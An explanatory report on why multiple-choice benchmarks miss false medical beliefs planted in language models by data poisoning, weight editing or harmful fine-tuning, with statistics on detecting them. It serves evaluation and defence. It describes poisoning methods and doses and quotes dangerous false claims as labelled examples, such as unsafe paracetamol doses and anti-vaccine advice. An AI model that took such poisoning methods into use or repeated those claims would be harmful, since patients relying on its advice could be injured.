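# Why multiple-choice knowledge tests miss corrupted beliefs that surface in free-form generation

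## What a multiple-choice score measures and what a corrupted belief is

People usually test what a large language model knows with a multiple-choice exam, but a model can choose the right answer on the exam and still give a wrong one when it writes freely. Suppose a tester asks a model for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult and offers 2, 4, 6 and 8 grams. The model correctly picks 4 grams. Later, a user with a bad back asks the same model how to manage the pain. In the middle of otherwise sensible advice, the model says that up to 6 grams a day is fine, a dose that can damage the liver.

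Developers rely on multiple choice largely because it is easy to mark. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) explained that they built their widely used exam in this format because free text is hard to grade and has no standard metric. Users, however, mostly want free text. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) counted 71% of the tasks reported for OpenAI's GPT-4 as multiple choice, and estimated that only about 7% of the requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to judge or compare answers. These counts are a few years old, but people still don't usually list possible answers when they ask a model a question.

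### Tokens and log-probabilities

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Exam scores and medical advice both come from these probabilities, but in different ways.

The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken with the earlier ones already in place. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so evaluators add logarithms instead:

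log P(answer | prompt) = log P(token 1 | prompt) + log P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, its probability is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and its log-probability is −0.69 − 1.61 = −2.30. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and a value closer to zero means a more probable answer. A difference between two log-probabilities corresponds to a ratio of probabilities, so an answer whose log-probability is 0.69 higher than another's is twice as probable.

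### Three ways to score an item

One way to score a multiple-choice test is to compare the probabilities a model gives to the option letters. Hendrycks and colleagues' prompt lists the question and its four options and ends with "Answer:". The evaluator then takes whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the model's choice, even if all four are improbable. Hugging Face's explainer *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives the example of a model that earns the point because it ranks the right letter above the other three, although its most probable next word is "Zygote".

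A second method scores the text of each option. In the simplest version, the evaluator appends one option at a time to the question and records its log-probability. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out that the order of the options cannot affect this score, because the prompt never includes the alternatives. The length of an option does affect it, because every extra token lowers the total. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compare two common corrections, which are dividing by the number of characters and subtracting the log-probability the option would have without the question. Scoring by letter and scoring by text are both forms of option ranking, in which the evaluator considers only which listed option is most probable under the model.

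In the third method, the model writes a reply and the evaluator extracts the option it names. This is often the only method available for closed commercial models, because outsiders cannot see the probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) ranks options for open models and uses written answers for closed ones. This method also avoids an error in letter scoring. A reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", an example from *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025), counts as A if the evaluator reads only the first token.

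The scoring method can change a score substantially. Hugging Face ran the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on one exam in 2023 and got 63.6% by comparing letters, 63.7% from the letter the model generated, and 48.8% by comparing letter and option text together. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that a small Gemma model scored 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written answer, while a Mistral model of similar size scored about the same with both methods (53.2% and 53.6%). In the worst cases in *My Answer is C* (2024), the two methods disagreed on more than 60% of items. These models were small by today's standards and the exact gaps have surely changed, so the figures are mainly a reason to check the scoring method before interpreting a result.

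All three methods also require the evaluator to write down the true answer in advance, which matters more here than their differences. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, tested how much it helps a model to see the options together. They turned exam questions into freestanding statements, one per option, and checked whether a model assigned the true statement a higher probability than the false ones. Across 95 models, accuracy on this measure rose slowly with size, while accuracy on the ordinary exam question, with the options listed, rose steeply. In a smaller control run, ranking the options by probability with the whole question in the prompt, options included, gave results much like asking for a written choice. So the gap seems to depend on whether the model sees the list, rather than on whether its answer is read from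 probabilities or text. Bondielli and colleagues interpret the gap as the result of a learned skill of selecting answers, which fits the data, although likelihoods are also sensitive to wording.

### Writing without options

In free-form generation, the model writes its answer instead of choosing from a list. It produces a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The software may always take the most probable token (greedy decoding), which gives the same answer every time, or it may draw at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling), in which case the same question can produce a safe dose in one run and an unsafe dose in another. With either method, the early words affect the later ones. When the model in the paracetamol case names a dose, it is completing a sentence about back pain that it wrote itself.

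A model can therefore prefer the truth in a comparison without being likely to write it. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), an experiment with planted false capital cities, states that its preference score compares two named candidates and does not give the probability of generating either. Suppose that at some point in the advice the model gives 3% probability to the true dose and 1% to the false one. Option ranking would favor the true dose three to one, but the other 96% is spread over other continuations, and the dose the user finally reads depends on where those lead.

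*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) gives a measured example of the same effect in a tiny model (86 million parameters) trained on contradictory data. The correct completion scored 77.6% when compared with one sampled error at a time, but held 59.0% of the probability when compared with all possible errors.

Models with no planted false beliefs also do much worse without answer options. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested fourteen such current models on medical exam questions, and mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when they withheld the options. A gap between multiple-choice and free-form accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a model holds a corrupted belief.

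### The usual exams

Four exams come up again and again in this literature, and their items differ in ways that affect what they could catch.

In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) compiled MedQA from medical board exam questions in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Evaluators of English-language models mostly use the 1,273 American test items. A typical item presents a long case history. In one, a 27-year-old man has pain on urination after a trip to Cancun, his urine culture is negative, and the model must choose among chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and the syphilis bacterium.

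*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) has much shorter questions, averaging about 13 tokens. It contains about 193,000 questions from Indian postgraduate entrance exams and mock tests, covering 21 subjects. In a hand-sorted sample of the answers, 22% were drug names and 11% were doses, so a question like the paracetamol one would fit in well. The answers to the official test set are not public, so evaluators tend to use the development set of 4,183 questions, as *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2026) did.

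PubMedQA is unusual among these tests. Its 500 test items are research questions, such as whether statins before heart bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation, and the permitted answers are yes, no and maybe. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) supplies the abstract of the relevant study with its conclusion removed. A model can therefore do well by reading the numbers in the abstract, regardless of what it would write about statins unprompted. Some evaluators remove the abstract, a variant that *SEMA-RAG* (2026) uses to test whether a system can find the evidence itself.

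MMLU is an exam by Hendrycks and colleagues with 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Medicine is a small part of it, with 1,089 questions in the medical subset in *SEMA-RAG*. In one of them, a man has low blood calcium after thyroid surgery, and the test-taker has to choose the damaged vessel that explains it.

The best models now score very well on most of these tests. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's September 2026 runs, the top scores were 94.7% on MedQA, 83.8% on MedMCQA and 81.6% on PubMedQA.

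### What counts as a corrupted belief

Researchers who deliberately plant false facts in language models say a model believes a claim to the extent that it acts as though the claim were true. This behavioural definition leaves open whether models believe anything in the human sense. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it as the basis for their measure of "belief depth" in *Believe It or Not*. One of their planted facts is that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F. Repeating the number when asked is weak evidence of belief, so they also test whether the model uses it when writing code for a smart oven and whether it holds to the number under challenge. In addition to these behavioural tests, they check the model's internal activations.

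A model's behaviour need not be consistent, though. Slocum and colleagues trained one model on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used the false law when solving physics problems, but it could pick out the error when asked to criticise a text that made the same claim. A definition of belief that required consistency would exclude both this case and the paracetamol case. In this report, a corrupted belief is therefore a false claim, acquired in training or by editing, that a model acts on in at least some settings.

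Two kinds of error still don't count as corrupted beliefs. One is a simple slip. A model with no firm information about a drug may state a different wrong dose each time, whereas a corrupted belief tends to produce the same one. The other is an error caused by misleading material in the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues gave the biomedical model Meditron3-8B documents that supported the wrong answers to health questions, its accuracy dropped from 82.4% to 60.8%. The documents did not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so they would not have affected its answers to the next user.

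Corrupted beliefs can get into a model's weights in several ways. The training text may contain false documents, whether planted deliberately or picked up from bad medical advice on the internet. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025), a survey of attacks, cites an experiment in which medical misinformation in 0.001% of the training tokens made harmful output more likely. Training does not reliably remove such errors. In the small models of *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, errors that followed one coherent false rule survived, and the models favored the truth mainly when the errors were inconsistent. A developer may also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, some of which may contain wrong answers. Finally, someone may edit the weights directly to change one stored association. Slocum and colleagues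 found that such edits often implant only a single aspect of a false fact, while fine-tuning on documents written as if the fact were true often produced something much closer to ordinary knowledge.

Further training can also damage a model even when the training data is true. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, some models trained on true statements answered every direct question correctly but failed most of the decisions they had to write out. Without a control model trained the same way on true statements, researchers can easily blame a planted falsehood for damage caused by the training itself.

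### Two ways for an exam to miss it

The model that writes 6 grams might have an unchanged exam score for either of two reasons. The exam may not have asked about the maximum dose of paracetamol, in which case the score would be the same even if the model got that dose wrong in every format. Or the exam may have asked, and the model picked 4 grams when it was listed as an option. The first is a gap in coverage and the second is a misleading format, though people tend to describe both as "benchmarks missed it". More questions will close a gap in coverage, provided someone can guess which facts to ask about, but if the format is at fault, even a thousand more questions of the same kind may not reveal the error.

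The two explanations are easy to tell apart when the false fact is known. A tester can give the model a multiple-choice item on that fact, then ask for the same fact in free text. If the model picks the false answer, 6 grams, from the list, the original exam lacked the question, but if it picks 4 and still writes 6 in free text, the format is the problem. PubMedQA's items are harder to classify, since one may test the corrupted fact and also include the evidence against it. Format is probably the better label for these, because the exam does include the item and the model answers it correctly with the help of evidence that won't be present when a user asks.

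Many reports of corrupted models omit this check. They show only that a broad exam score held steady while free text got worse, which is consistent with either explanation.

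## Medical models that passed exams and wrote false advice

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) report the best-known case of a model passing its exams while giving false advice. They replaced 0.001% of a training set with medical misinformation and trained language models on the result. The models matched clean ones on the usual medical exams but were more likely to write harmful medical statements. Later writers often cite the study as evidence that benchmarks can't detect corrupted models, which may be true. However, the study doesn't show whether the exams covered the wrong material or used the wrong question format, and it may not even rule out that the models were too weak for their scores to fall.

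### Misinformation in the training text

Alber's team worked with the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and replaced some of the text with false articles. According to a *New Scientist* article, reposted as Kowatek's *Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI*, the team trained six models with an architecture like that of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Medical experts then read 5,400 passages written by the models, without knowing which came from poisoned models. For comparison, the team used a single baseline model trained without the false articles.

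In the first experiments, the false text made up 0.5% or 1% of either the whole dataset or only the text on the targeted field; the two news accounts differ on which. The poisoned models wrote that covid-19 vaccines and antidepressants are ineffective, and that metoprolol, a drug for high blood pressure, also treats asthma. They also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the false articles did not cover.

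The team then used less false text, all of it about vaccines. At one million tokens in 100 billion, or 0.001%, harmful content rose by 4.8%, according to the paper as quoted in Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well*. Carew's summary of the study for physicians gives a P value of 0.038, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time.

The 4.8% increase in harmful passages is almost certainly in percentage points, or about one extra harmful passage in twenty, though most accounts don't specify. TechSpot reports that just over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this dose. If the harm rate was anywhere near that, a relative rise of 4.8% would be about a third of a percentage point, and the experts would have had to read tens of thousands of passages from each model to detect it.

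The poisoned models did about as well as the controls on all five medical benchmarks. NYU Langone, the hospital where Alber and colleagues work, called this result unexpected. Their remedy was to check what a model writes against a database of medical relationships.

The harm result has some weaknesses. The first experiments had only one clean baseline, so it is hard to know how much two clean models would have differed from each other, and a P value calculated over passages does not measure that variation. Carew also notes that the team used only one training dataset. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review by Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), describes the prompts as adversarial, which would make the harm rate a poor guide to what ordinary patients would see. The finding is still plausible, but the 4.8-point difference is modest and comes from one laboratory.

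### False facts written into the weights

In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) changed about 1% of a trained model's weights, without altering the training data, so that it would complete a chosen statement falsely. One of their examples is a model that gives twice the maximum safe dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol).

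They tested 1,025 false facts on models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. For each fact, they compared the probabilities of a true and a false completion before and after the edit. An unedited model would complete "Insulin is a common medication that treats" with "hyperglycemia" (high blood sugar). After the edit, the opposite condition, "hypoglycemia", became much more probable, and the change persisted when they reworded the prompt.

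The false facts also appeared in the models' free text. After an edit about nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, the model GPT-J wrote in several contexts that the drug treats high blood sugar. Across the whole set, the models' writing became more similar to the false statements, as measured by an automatic score. That score is weaker evidence than the examples, because a passage that denies a claim can score about as high as one that endorses it.

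Han and colleagues cite unchanged perplexity as evidence that the damage was hard to detect. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token of a text, so a lower value means better prediction. It is a reasonable check that an edit hasn't wrecked a model, but very few tokens of ordinary text depend on what insulin treats. Unchanged perplexity is therefore weak evidence about whether an exam would have caught the false facts.

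They tested this more directly with a second set of facts. They took the American medical licensing questions in MedQA, removed those that required calculation, and wrote false statements related to the rest, 1,048 in all. They then put the questions to Llama-3 8B with and without the false statements edited in. The edited model gave a different answer on 36.0% of the questions. Random sampling can't explain the changes, because both models always chose the most probable token.

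This is a large effect, and it is the best evidence in these studies that an exam can detect corrupted facts when its questions cover them. But a changed answer is not necessarily wrong, since the original model may have been wrong already. Han and colleagues also compared the edited model only with the untouched one, not with a model edited in the same way to hold true statements, so some answers may have changed because of the editing itself rather than the false content.

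The other 64% of answers stayed the same, possibly because some edits failed or because some false statements concerned a question's topic without bearing on its answer. The model may also have absorbed the false fact and still picked the right option, which would be the format effect. Telling these explanations apart would require open questions on the same facts.

### Fine-tuning on harmful answers

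In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025), Yang, Jin and colleagues used stronger models and better controls. They fine-tuned each model on real patient notes paired with harmful recommendations, and a control on notes paired with normal recommendations. The harmful recommendations discouraged vaccination, suggested dangerous drug combinations or ordered unnecessary scans.

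In free-text answers, GPT-4o recommended vaccines in 99.5% of cases after clean fine-tuning and 20.4% after poisoned fine-tuning. It recommended dangerous drug combinations in 0.5% of cases after clean fine-tuning and 60.2% after poisoned fine-tuning, while its rate of recommending MRI scans rose from 45.5% to 97.0%. Llama-3.3 70B changed in the same way, with dangerous combinations rising from 5.5% to 94.5%.

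Comparing the poisoned model only with the original model would understate the effect of poisoning. Llama-2 70B recommended vaccines in 8.0% of cases before any fine-tuning and 2.5% after poisoned fine-tuning, but 86.6% after clean fine-tuning.

Yang and colleagues then gave the GPT-4o versions three standard exams. The standard errors are about 1.1 points for MedQA, 0.7 for MedMCQA and 1.5 for PubMedQA.

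| GPT-4o fine-tuned on | MedQA (%) | MedMCQA (%) | PubMedQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine advice, clean | 81.9 | 73.6 | 64.3 |
| Vaccine advice, poisoned | 78.9 | 69.9 | 62.3 |
| Drug advice, clean | 80.8 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| Drug advice, poisoned | 80.2 | 71.7 | 61.2 |
| Test advice, clean | 80.2 | 72.4 | 61.6 |
| Test advice, poisoned | 81.5 | 72.7 | 64.3 |

Yang and colleagues describe the clean and poisoned scores as similar, and overall they are. The poisoned models scored about 1.4 points lower on average across the nine comparisons, though the models with poisoned test advice scored slightly higher than their controls. But two drops are too big to dismiss as noise from the choice of questions. MedMCQA scores fell by 3.7 points after the poisoned vaccine training, and PubMedQA scores fell by 6.5 points after the poisoned drug training.

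The PubMedQA drop is weaker evidence of damage than it looks, because the three clean models differ by 6.1 points on that exam. On MedMCQA they are within 1.2 points of each other, so the drop there probably reflects real damage. But a hospital that saw a score of 69.9%, with no clean model's score to compare it with, would have no reason to suspect a model that now recommends vaccines in a fifth of cases.

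The weights gave a clearer signal. In Llama-3.3 70B, Yang and colleagues examined the adapters, small matrices that this kind of fine-tuning adds while leaving the original weights unchanged. The largest values in these matrices tended to be bigger when more of the training examples were poisoned. Shrinking the large values cut unnecessary X-ray recommendations from 100% to 72%, but had less effect on some other tasks. The method also needs a clean set of adapters for comparison. The exam scores came from a different model, so nobody has shown both results in the same model.

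The fine-tuned models may have kept all their medical knowledge. Yang and colleagues also instructed unmodified models to give harmful advice, and GPT-4o suggested dangerous drug combinations in 61.2% of cases, almost exactly the rate they got by poisoned fine-tuning. GPT-4o still had whatever knowledge it had before, because its weights had not changed. *When Helpfulness Backfires* reports more generally that models often write medical misinformation on request even when they have the knowledge to recognise that the request is flawed.

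Something similar happens with misinformation that nobody planted for an experiment. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) compared direct questions about disputed medical claims with questions that took the claims for granted. Medically adapted models supported the claims in 17% of answers to the direct questions and 27% of answers to the others. When asked whether there was any evidence that vaccines contain microchips, all the models denied it, but two of them, Alpaca and Flan-T5, offered technical-sounding explanations when asked how the microchips got there. These models may have been going along with the question, which a user would find hard to tell from a false belief.

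Poisoned fine-tuning could have taught GPT-4o to answer patient notes with bad advice while leaving the rest of its medical knowledge intact. This would still count as a corrupted belief, because the model learned to act on false claims in at least one setting. But it would also explain the exam scores without any special weakness in multiple-choice tests, since none of the three exams involves writing recommendations for a patient's chart.

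### Free text that looks normal

An alternative to exams is to measure the text a model writes, but the result depends heavily on the measure. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) corrupted BioGPT, an older biomedical model, and a version of it that they had fine-tuned on 65,000 breast cancer notes. They did this either by further training on answers that contained an inappropriate drug name or by editing a single association in the weights. In one example, a corrupted model recommends mesna for pain instead of Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol.

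They then asked questions about treatment and side effects and scored the answers with four standard automatic measures. Perplexity, calculated with a separate language model, estimates how fluent the text is. A coherence score measures how closely an answer relates to its question, while MAUVE and ROUGE-1 compare the answers with reference text. The poisoned models scored about the same as the clean ones on all four measures.

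ROUGE-1 can miss a wrong drug name because it only counts the words that an answer shares with the reference. If the reference is "Take Tylenol for pain after surgery" and the model writes "Take mesna for pain after surgery", five of the six words match. The drug name gets no more weight than the word "for". Measures of fluency and coherence can miss the error too, because a sentence that names the wrong drug can still be good English and on topic.

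The edited models did score worse, which Das and colleagues attributed to edits that sometimes produced incoherent text. Counting how often the inserted drug names appeared separated the models with poisoned training from the clean ones, but that only works for someone who already knows which names to count. The experiment included no exam, so it can't show whether multiple choice would have done better. It does show that free text reveals a false claim only if the grading checks that claim.

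### Was there room for the scores to fall?

An exam can also miss damage because the model was never good at the exam. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest. Its expected score is

score = k + (1 − k) / 4

A model that scores 80% on this test can answer about 73% of the questions without guessing, while one that scores 28% can answer only 4%. If poisoning left each model guessing on a tenth of the questions it could previously answer, the strong model's score would fall by 5.5 points and the weak model's by 0.3. On an exam of 1,273 questions, the length of MedQA's American test, the standard error of either score is a little over one point, so the weak model's drop would be too small to detect, while the strong model's would be clear.

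A serious objection to the usual reading of Alber and colleagues is that even their clean models may have been guessing on the exams. According to published summaries, the poisoned models matched the clean ones, but the summaries don't give the scores. The models had a GPT-3-like design, and those in the 0.001% experiment were trained on 100 billion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for Llama 2. Models trained on so little text were probably not very good at medical exams. If the clean models scored near 25%, which is chance on four-option questions, the matching scores would not show that multiple-choice tests miss corrupted beliefs.

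Even with a floor of this kind, an exam could reveal a planted belief in a weak model if enough of the questions covered that belief. A model that has learned a specific falsehood picks the false option instead of guessing, so its accuracy on those questions can drop well below chance.

A floor effect can't explain Yang and colleagues' results for GPT-4o. After clean fine-tuning, the model scored about 80% on MedQA and over 70% on MedMCQA, far above the 25% expected from guessing, and its scores fell very little after poisoned fine-tuning. So at least one strong model gave bad advice even though its exam scores stayed steady.

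### Did the exams ask about the corrupted topics?

Limited test coverage is harder to rule out as an explanation. At the lowest dose, Alber and colleagues corrupted only text about vaccines, and a broad medical exam has few questions about vaccines. Even a model that got all of them wrong might not have scored noticeably lower.

The results at higher doses are harder to explain, because those models also wrote more harmful text on subjects outside the targeted topics. If the damage spread across medicine, some of it should have overlapped with the exam material. The scores might have held steady because the models were already scoring near chance, because the damage was spread too thinly to show, or because the models could still pick the right option for facts they got wrong in writing. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

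Of the four experiments, only Han and colleagues' second matched exam questions to the corrupted facts, and more than a third of the answers changed. This suggests that exams miss corrupted beliefs largely because they don't ask about them. But the free-text tests used the other set of 1,025 facts, so we can't check whether a false fact that the exam question missed appeared in the model's writing. None of the four experiments shows a model choosing the true answer from a list and then writing the false one about the same fact. They show that models can pass broad exams and still give dangerous advice, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the exams, but they are weak evidence that the multiple-choice format is to blame.

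### Larger and newer models

The *New Scientist* article describes models that the research team trained itself. NYU Langone's account says that the team targeted popular models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, but this appears to be a mistake. The passage about LLaMA 2 that TechSpot quotes is an estimate of what a similar attack would require. There is therefore still reason to question whether the result applies to large models.

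Size does not seem to protect a model from corruption. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) argues that corruption depends on how many false documents a model sees, and that adding more clean data does not dilute them much. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, reach the same conclusion from a review of 41 studies, which included successful attacks on language models of up to 13 billion parameters. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites an experiment in which a 72-billion-parameter model picked up hidden harmful behaviour more easily than one with 1.5 billion.

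Much of this work concerns backdoors, in which a model misbehaves only when a secret phrase appears in the prompt. Alber and colleagues' models needed no such phrase, so a rule about backdoors may not apply exactly to false medical facts. Yang and colleagues, whose results are more relevant here, found that Llama-3.3 70B was easier to corrupt than the older Llama-2 models and that GPT-4o was no more resistant than GPT-4.

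In October 2026, *Misinformation Without Triggers* reported exam scores for Qwen3.5-9B, a recent model, after it learned a false fact about the spleen. Its score on 14,042 MMLU questions fell by 8.0 points, so the score had room to fall. But a matched control, trained in the same way on the true fact, fell only 0.2 points less. In a similar experiment with false capital cities, the model scored 4.4 points below the original model and 0.3 below the control.

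The exam therefore showed plenty of damage, but nearly all of it came from the additional training rather than the falsehood. The average also hid some large changes in individual subjects. The score for anatomy, the MMLU subject closest to the spleen, fell by 15.6 points, but it also fell by 10.4 in the model that learned false capitals, so even this drop isn't clear evidence of a corrupted belief about the spleen.

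Alber and colleagues' full design put false medical text in the training data and had clinicians read the output. No one appears to have repeated it on a model that does well on medical exams, whose scores would have room to fall. Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) write in *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* that leading models now score close to the maximum on licensing-style questions, although they warn that some may have seen the questions in training. A model that has memorised an exam could still pass it after losing the knowledge the exam is meant to test.

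## Why a broad exam average barely moves when a few facts are corrupted

A strong model can take on a dangerous false belief and keep almost the same exam score, because a broad exam asks very little about any one fact. The arithmetic is short:

fall in accuracy = (share of items that touch the corrupted facts) × (share of those items that flip from right to wrong)

MedQA has 1,273 test questions. If ten of them depend on the corrupted facts and five of those flip from right to wrong, accuracy falls by 5/1,273, or about 0.4 percentage points, so a model that scored 60.0% now scores 59.6%. Getting all ten wrong would lower accuracy only slightly more, since a model at that level probably had only about six of them right to begin with.

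A fall of that size disappears into the uncertainty of the score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats an exam's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions, which gives the usual standard error:

standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of items)

At 60% accuracy on 1,273 items, the standard error of a score is about 1.4 points. The models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that Zhang and colleagues tested scored between 60% and 64% on MedQA, so the example is realistic for models of that size. Comparing two models involves two uncertain scores, which raises the standard error of the difference to about 1.9 points. The second model would have to lose nearly 50 questions before the drop passed the usual 95% confidence threshold. Today's best models score around 95%, where the standard error of one score is 0.6 points, still larger than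 the fall from corrupting a few facts.

So a tester who sees an unchanged average learns almost nothing about whether someone has corrupted a handful of facts, because the score would look the same either way.

Experiments with planted errors fit this, though not perfectly. In *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, Peng, Wu and Chen (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on documents with one detail changed, such as the year Nvidia was founded. With 250 false samples, errors about the altered details rose by more than 23 points, while the MMLU score fell only from 68.3% to 67.1%. Peng and colleagues describe the damage as localized, but the altered details can't explain most of the MMLU drop. It amounts to about 170 of the test's 14,042 questions, and MMLU can't contain anywhere near that many about those details. The most likely cause is the fine-tuning itself, but the paper reports no exam scores for a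 model fine-tuned on the unaltered documents, so its results can't confirm this.

*PoisonForge* (2026) compares twelve models before and after poisoning on three general exams, for 36 comparisons in all. The average absolute change was 1.0 point, the largest was 3.4 points, and 16 of the scores rose. These changes look like random fluctuation, as the paper concludes, but it too leaves the cause of the fluctuation unexplained.

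### Comparing the models item by item

The calculation above wastes information by treating the two models as if each had answered its own random set of questions. Both answered the same questions, and most questions are either easy for both or hard for both. A paired comparison uses only the questions where one model is right and the other is wrong. If b is the number that only the first model got right and c is the number that only the second got right, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/N, where N is the total number of questions.

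Quinn McNemar built a test on these two counts in 1947, and *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to language models. If neither model is better, each disagreement is like a coin toss. In the MedQA example, suppose the five corrupted items flip from right to wrong and no other answer changes. All five disagreements then go against the second model, which would happen by chance once in 32 tries. The 0.4-point fall, which could not be detected from the averages, now narrowly passes the 5% threshold.

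More generally, when the models are equally good, the standard error of the difference becomes

standard error = √(share of items on which the models differ / N)

If two models differ in correctness on 10% of MedQA's items, the paired standard error of the difference in their scores is 0.9 points, less than half the unpaired figure. Kübler and colleagues used the paired test to detect a 0.3-point fall in the accuracy of a compressed version of Llama-3.3 70B on about 20,000 questions.

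*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that evaluators can detect smaller differences between models when the models write their answers and the evaluator averages over several attempts. On a coding exam with 164 problems, two typical models have to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to detect the difference. Pairing the models' results on each problem lowers this to 8 points, and averaging over attempts as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging doesn't help when the evaluator reads option probabilities directly, because that involves no random sampling of answers.

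### Answers that flip for no interesting reason

Five answers flipped by corruption are hard to detect because other answers are likely to change between runs too. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice with the same command, 1.3% of its scored answers changed, because small rounding errors can change a close decision. Changing the hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8%. Some of their benchmarks ask for long written answers, so an exam scored by option ranking may be steadier. Still, 1.3% of MedQA is about 16 questions. If eight of those change from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right, and the five corrupted items also become wrong, the model loses 13 correct answers and gains 8. Chance alone gives a result at least that bad about 19% of the time.

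Changing the model flips many more answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that in compressed models, similar numbers of answers went from right to wrong and from wrong to right, so accuracy hardly moved. Further training also flips answers. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) follows individual mathematics problems through the training of a 7-billion-parameter model and finds that answers often alternate between right and wrong from one saved version to the next.

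Guessing could account for a lot of this. A model that scores 60% on four-option questions by knowing some answers and guessing the rest would be guessing on about 680 of MedQA's items and getting about 170 of them right by luck. If retraining reshuffled all of those guesses, about 127 right answers would turn wrong and about 127 wrong ones would turn right, with no change in what the model knows. Real models don't guess so randomly, and the true number is surely lower, but the estimate gives an idea of how much random change could obscure the effect of five corrupted items.

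In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) respond by counting losses and gains separately and correcting both for lucky guesses. They argue that facts don't substitute for one another, so recalling one American president can't make up for forgetting another. I think the point is even stronger in medicine, where learning about a new enzyme doesn't make up for getting a dose wrong.

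### Separating the falsehood from the training

A paired test can show that a retrained model is worse than the original, but it can't show why. With a matched control, trained in the same way on true statements, the change from the original model splits into two parts:

false-trained − original = (true-trained − original) + (false-trained − true-trained)

The first part is damage from training as such, and the second is whatever the falsehood added.

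*Misinformation Without Triggers*, by Tian and Rizoiu, included such controls in its Qwen3.5-9B experiments. In one pair of models, one learned that the capital of Spain is Beijing and the other that it is Madrid. In a second pair, one learned that the spleen is on the right side of the body and the other, correctly, that it is on the left. The two sets of spleen documents had the same number of tokens and used the words "left" and "right" equally often. The original model scored 77.35% on MMLU.

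| Subject of the training | True version (%) | False version (%) | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Spain | 73.28 | 72.97 | −0.31 | −0.86 to +0.24 |
| Position of the spleen | 69.56 | 69.35 | −0.21 | −0.51 to +0.09 |

Both intervals include zero, so the exam gives no clear sign that either falsehood did harm beyond the damage from training.

The falsehood could directly account for little of the score difference. In the spleen pair, only the control answered 232 questions correctly and only the false-trained model answered another 202 correctly, a net difference of 30. But a word search finds only six MMLU questions that mention the spleen, and only two of those ask where it is. Getting both wrong would have lowered the score by 0.014 points. The search can miss questions that depend on the spleen's position without naming it, but hardly enough to matter.

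The false-trained model got both questions right, although it preferred the false answer on all 12 of Tian and Rizoiu's direct tests about the spleen's position. Two questions are too few to prove much, but they suggest that poor coverage may not be the whole explanation.

A single control can be unreliable. Tian and Rizoiu repeated the training twice more with different random seeds. The spleen results barely changed, with differences between −0.21 and −0.04 points. For the capital of Spain, the three differences were −0.31, −0.35 and +10.45. The last was large because one control collapsed to 61.1%, not because believing the capital was Beijing improved the model. The intervals in the table don't account for this kind of failure, since they cover only the choice of questions and not variation between training runs. A careful tester would therefore train several controls, though even one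 is much better than none.

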